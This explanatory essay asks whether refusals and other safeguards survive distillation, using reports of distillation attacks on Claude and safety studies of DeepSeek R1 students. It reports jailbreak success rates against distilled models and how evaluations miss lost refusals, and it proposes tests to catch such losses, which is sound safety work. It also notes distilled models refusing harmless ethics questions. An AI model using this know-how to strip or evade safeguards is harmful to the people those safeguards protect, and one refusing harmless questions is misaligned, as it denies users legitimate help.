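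In February 2026, Anthropic accused three laboratories of secretly training their models on replies from Claude, its family of models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The requests mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives far larger numbers for the following months, including 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July.

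These counts come from traffic logs. Separately, Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) makes a different claim, that developers have released distilled models "without proportionally robust safeguards". This claim is about what developers chose to do, and it could be true even if distillation preserved every refusal. To test whether refusals transfer, one would send the same harmful requests to Claude and to a student trained on its replies. The February and September reports contain no such comparison.

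Some safeguards can't transfer to a distilled copy because they aren't in the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a system in which DeepSeek's official service checks each user's message against a list of keywords, and a second model reviews the flagged conversations and can have a reply withdrawn. This system doesn't come with the downloadable weights, but the paper reports that it makes the official service much safer, especially against jailbreaks.

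The amount of information that 16 million exchanges could carry is easy to estimate roughly. Assume that each reply has 1,000 tokens and that each token carries 2 bits the student didn't already have. Both figures are assumptions, not measurements. Then

$$1.6\times10^{7}\times1{,}000\times2=3.2\times10^{10}\ \text{bits}=4\ \text{GB}.$$

At 1 bit per token, the total would be 2 GB, and long coding sessions could contain ten times as many tokens. If each laboratory used only its own exchanges, MiniMax had over 3 GB and DeepSeek about 38 MB. Even 38 MB is about 300 million bits, more than 3,000 times the 81,000 bits in the earlier refusal boundary example.

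The exchanges could therefore have carried a refusal rule. But requests for code rarely lead to refusals, and someone who wants to copy a skill has good reason to discard any that do appear. If the resulting students lack Claude's refusals, the cause is more likely to be missing examples than a shortage of bits. Traits can pass through unrelated text, but only weakly between models that don't share weights. One detail in the February report suggests that laboratories can copy caution when they want it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

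### DeepSeek's released students

DeepSeek has also distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into six students with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, which anyone can download and test. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared each with an "Instruct" model, a version that its developer had trained to follow instructions. One test asked the models to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions, and another asked them risky questions directly. Each cell gives the Instruct model's result first and the student's second:

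| Student | Risks identified | Risky questions refused | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 51.5% → 54.4% | 59.0% → 59.0% | 15.8% → 7.1% |
| Qwen, 7B | 70.0% → 66.5% | 64.2% → 60.5% | 7.1% → 3.0% |
| Llama, 8B | 69.2% → 76.5% | 60.7% → 59.4% | 3.7% → 3.0% |
| Qwen, 14B | 91.6% → 81.9% | 63.9% → 59.4% | 0.0% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, 32B | 87.7% → 82.1% | 63.7% → 62.9% | 0.0% → 0.9% |
| Llama, 70B | 87.4% → 82.6% | 52.5% → 55.1% | 6.9% → 3.5% |

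Small size does not appear to be the cause, because the smallest student kept its refusal rate and gave fewer harmful replies, while the 14-billion-weight student lost the most on both risk identification and refusal. However, the changes in refusal are small. The percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions, and if a fifth of the outcomes changed, the standard error of a shift would be about 2 points. All six students also got worse at recognising discrimination, by 2 to 25 points, a consistent loss that is not visible in the overall scores.

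Adversarial tests show much larger losses. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models and ranked the R1 students among the three most vulnerable families. In one test, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against a 70-billion-weight Llama model and 58.6% of the time against the R1 student. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, report that distilled reasoning models resisted about 20% of adversarial requests, compared with 80% for their Instruct baselines.

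But the same distilled models refused 32% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%. They also leaked less private information. When examples in the prompt encouraged disclosure, the leak rate was 49.7%, down from 96.5%. A general loss of caution would not produce this mix of results.

The most dramatic figure comes from *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), where distillation from R1 lowered one architecture's score for adversarial robustness from 56.9 to 2.6. A different distillation method did much less harm to the same architecture, so size can't explain the difference. The score comes from tasks such as judging whether a review is positive after someone has subtly altered the text, so it doesn't measure refusal. These tasks have two or three possible answers, so guessing should score at least 33 if the score is plain accuracy. A result of 2.6 suggests that the student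 often failed to give a usable answer.

### Why these comparisons don't isolate distillation

The first difficulty is choosing a baseline to compare the student with. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek built the 7- and 8-billion-weight students from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, neither of which is an Instruct model. Zhang and colleagues compared these students with the Instruct versions. A student built from a model without safety training had no refusals to lose. The comparison therefore shows how two kinds of training changed the same starting model, and only one of them was meant to teach refusal. Studies also use different baselines. For the smallest student, Zhang and colleagues used a mathematics model, while Kini and colleagues used a general one to measure how far the student's outputs had drifted.

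Most of these studies also leave out the teacher. A faithful copy of a teacher that answers harmful requests will answer them too, so comparing the copy with its starting model is a poor measure of its accuracy. How safe R1 is depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that succeeded on all 50 harmful prompts tried, while DeepSeek reports results comparable to those of other leading models on most benchmarks. Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues' *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also leaves out the teacher. The 70-billion-weight version of R1 gave unsafe replies to 12% of 1,260 test prompts and OpenAI's o3-mini to 1.2%, but neither model is the other's teacher or starting point.

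R1 had a stage of safety training that used 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Its students trained only on about 800,000 of its outputs, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no documented safety training for them. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that redesigning the prompts used to generate the distillation data made four students markedly safer and hardly affected their reasoning, though they refused slightly more harmless requests.

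Training after distillation can hide a loss or repair it. Zhang and colleagues trained all the R1 models further on about 50,000 examples, a mix of safety instructions and worked reasoning. Refusals of risky questions rose by 18 points, and reasoning scores didn't fall noticeably. The models stayed the same size, so they were already large enough to refuse more often than DeepSeek's training had taught them to. Testing only the final versions would not reveal the earlier weakness.

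A student may be able to refuse more requests than its replies suggest, even without retraining. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces part of students' unsafe behaviour to the models they started from. Generating several replies and discarding those most typical of the starting model made the students safer, with little loss of general ability.

Across released models, size has at most a modest connection with safety. Li and colleagues tested 32 models of up to 235 billion weights, and the safest was GPT-OSS-20B, which its developer had explicitly trained to reason about safety rules. Deniz and colleagues found some sign of a minimum size. In the Qwen3.5 family, their overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion weights to 73.4 at 4 billion, then by only 3 more points up to 27 billion. That score averages nine kinds of test, including factual accuracy and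 secure programming, so it doesn't establish that refusal needs 4 billion weights.

Developers' own safety results for compressed models on phones and laptops are harder to find. According to Wang, the usual evidence for such models is a retained benchmark score, speed and memory use. A useful report would also give refusal rates for the original model and for the exact file that users download.

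### What an average can hide

Suppose a behaviour depends on one token in 10,000, such as the word that opens a refusal, and the copy's loss on that token is 10 nats higher than the original's. The copy then gives the right token about 1/22,000 of its original probability, so the behaviour has practically disappeared. Yet the mean loss rises by only

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\times10=0.001\ \text{nats},$$

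which raises perplexity by 0.1%. The 4-bit WaterSIC copy of a small Llama model, which worked well, had raised it by 1.6%. With enough text an engineer could measure a rise of 0.001 nats, but a tiny loss of accuracy on every token would produce the same number. If the test text contains no harmful requests, the mean doesn't change at all.

Random testing has a similar weakness. If a copy fails on a share $p$ of inputs, the probability of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test:

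$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

No failures in a test of 1,260 prompts, the number Arrieta and colleagues used, would put the failure rate below about 0.24% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test prompts. It also assumes that the judge detects every failure; if it misses half of them, the bound doubles.

Suppose that one user request in 10,000 is harmful and the copy answers half of those. An engineer would need to check about 60,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but only five if every request were harmful.

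Finding out whether the copy is worse than its original takes more prompts. When an engineer sends the same prompts to both models, the number needed to detect a shift four times in five, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.8\times\text{churn}}{\text{shift}^2}.$$

With 10% churn, detecting a shift of 2 percentage points takes about 2,000 prompts. Detecting a shift of 1 point takes four times as many. An 8-bit copy can serve as a control, as one did for Kaya.

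Targeted tests don't need a large random sample, but they cover only behaviours that somebody thought to test. A model's results on one kind of request are also a poor guide to its results on another. Deniz and colleagues found that a model's best and worst categories within a jailbreak test differed by 47 points on average. The 32-billion-weight R1 student declined most in recognising regional discrimination, by 38 points, and a test of another category would have missed this.

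An engineer can partly remedy this by running the teacher and student on a large, varied set of prompts, measuring the divergence on each, and reading the replies that differ most instead of taking the mean. A loss of 10 nats would then stand out even if nobody had anticipated it, provided that some prompt triggers the behaviour. Wang cites a related method for models that write or analyse code, which changes a program's form without changing what it does and checks whether student and teacher still agree. This method revealed behavioural differences of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed.

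### A statement of what was lost

Wang argues that these gaps follow from how researchers evaluate distillation. Let $\Phi(M,x)$ list everything relevant that one could observe about model $M$ on input $x$, including its answer, its confidence and whether it refuses. Training and testing look at only some of these, a selection written $P_A$. The student may match the teacher on that selection, but

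$$P_A\Phi(S,x)\approx P_A\Phi(T,x)\quad\text{does not imply}\quad\Phi(S,x)\approx\Phi(T,x).$$

Wang calls distillation a "lossy projection" for this reason. Two objects can cast the same shadow and still have different shapes. To measure a loss outside the main score, one chooses a capability $c$, a set of inputs $\mathcal D_c$ on which it matters, and a measure $d_c$ of the difference between the models' observed behaviour $\phi_c$:

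$$\Delta_c=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D_c}\big[d_c(\phi_c(T,x),\phi_c(S,x))\big].$$

This is still an average, but it is taken over inputs chosen because the capability matters there. For refusal, Wang recommends using unsafe requests near the boundary and harmless ones that a model might wrongly refuse.

Wang proposes that every distillation paper include a short Distillation Loss Statement. It would give the student's intended use and main score, the other capabilities that matter for that use, and the difficult inputs used to test them. It would also list the losses found, the relevant losses nobody measured, and the reasons for accepting them. For the R1 students, such a statement would have had to report refusal separately from mathematics and coding.

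The argument proves that a copy can score highly despite a serious loss, but it doesn't show that this usually happens. Wang sets no limit on acceptable losses, because a gap that is harmless in a writing assistant may be dangerous in a medical one. Some differences are improvements. A more basic weakness is that authors can report only the losses they think of, so the statement can miss unexpected losses, as any targeted test can. A laboratory that copies a model in secret also won't publish a statement.

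### An experiment to separate the causes

In real models, rare behaviours may also have narrow margins, complicated rules and few training examples, so a lost refusal fits several explanations. An experiment could separate them by planting invented rules in a teacher, such as "decline any request about these substances", where the substances don't exist. No student could know the rules beforehand. Each rule would have its own combination of three properties:

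- **Frequency.** The rule applies to 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% of the transfer set. In one set of runs, every rule has the same number of examples and only the amount of other text varies, since otherwise rare rules would also be the least practised.
- **Margin.** The teacher declines either 70% or 99.9% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.8 or 6.9 nats.
- **Complexity.** For a simple rule, the teacher declines every substance whose name has a certain ending. For a complex one, it declines a random half of 10,000 names, which takes 10,000 bits to describe.

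Several rules of each type could share one teacher, so a single student would test all the combinations. The students would range from far too small to more than large enough. Some would have to be full, holding as much as they can store, which most students in earlier experiments probably weren't. At 2 bits per weight, a student with a million weights can hold about 36,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, so researchers could train it on half that number, the full number or twice as many. Teacher and students should start from different random weights, to limit subliminal transfer.

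The tests would include names the teacher declines and similar ones it doesn't, because a full memory may produce false refusals as well as missed ones. The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause | Rules that students lose first | What brings them back |
|---|---|---|
| Too few bits | Rare and complex ones | A larger student with the same transfer set |
| Weak margins | Those the teacher follows hesitantly, rare or common | A teacher that follows them firmly |
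| Too few examples | Those with the fewest examples, at every student size | More examples |
| Overwriting | Those the student knew before distillation | Practising the old rules during distillation |

Testing the last row requires a second group of students that learn some of the rules before distillation. Researchers could also round the teacher's weights to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, which would test margins without new training. Invented rules in small models may behave differently from refusals in large ones, so researchers would need to repeat a clear result on a chat model whose developer has published its training data.

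The most informative run would keep the student's size and transfer set fixed and give one lost rule more weight in the objective. If the student recovered that rule without getting worse at the others, the objective had caused the loss, as with the repaired copies. If every recovered rule led to the loss of others of similar complexity, and better training didn't help, the student had probably reached its capacity.
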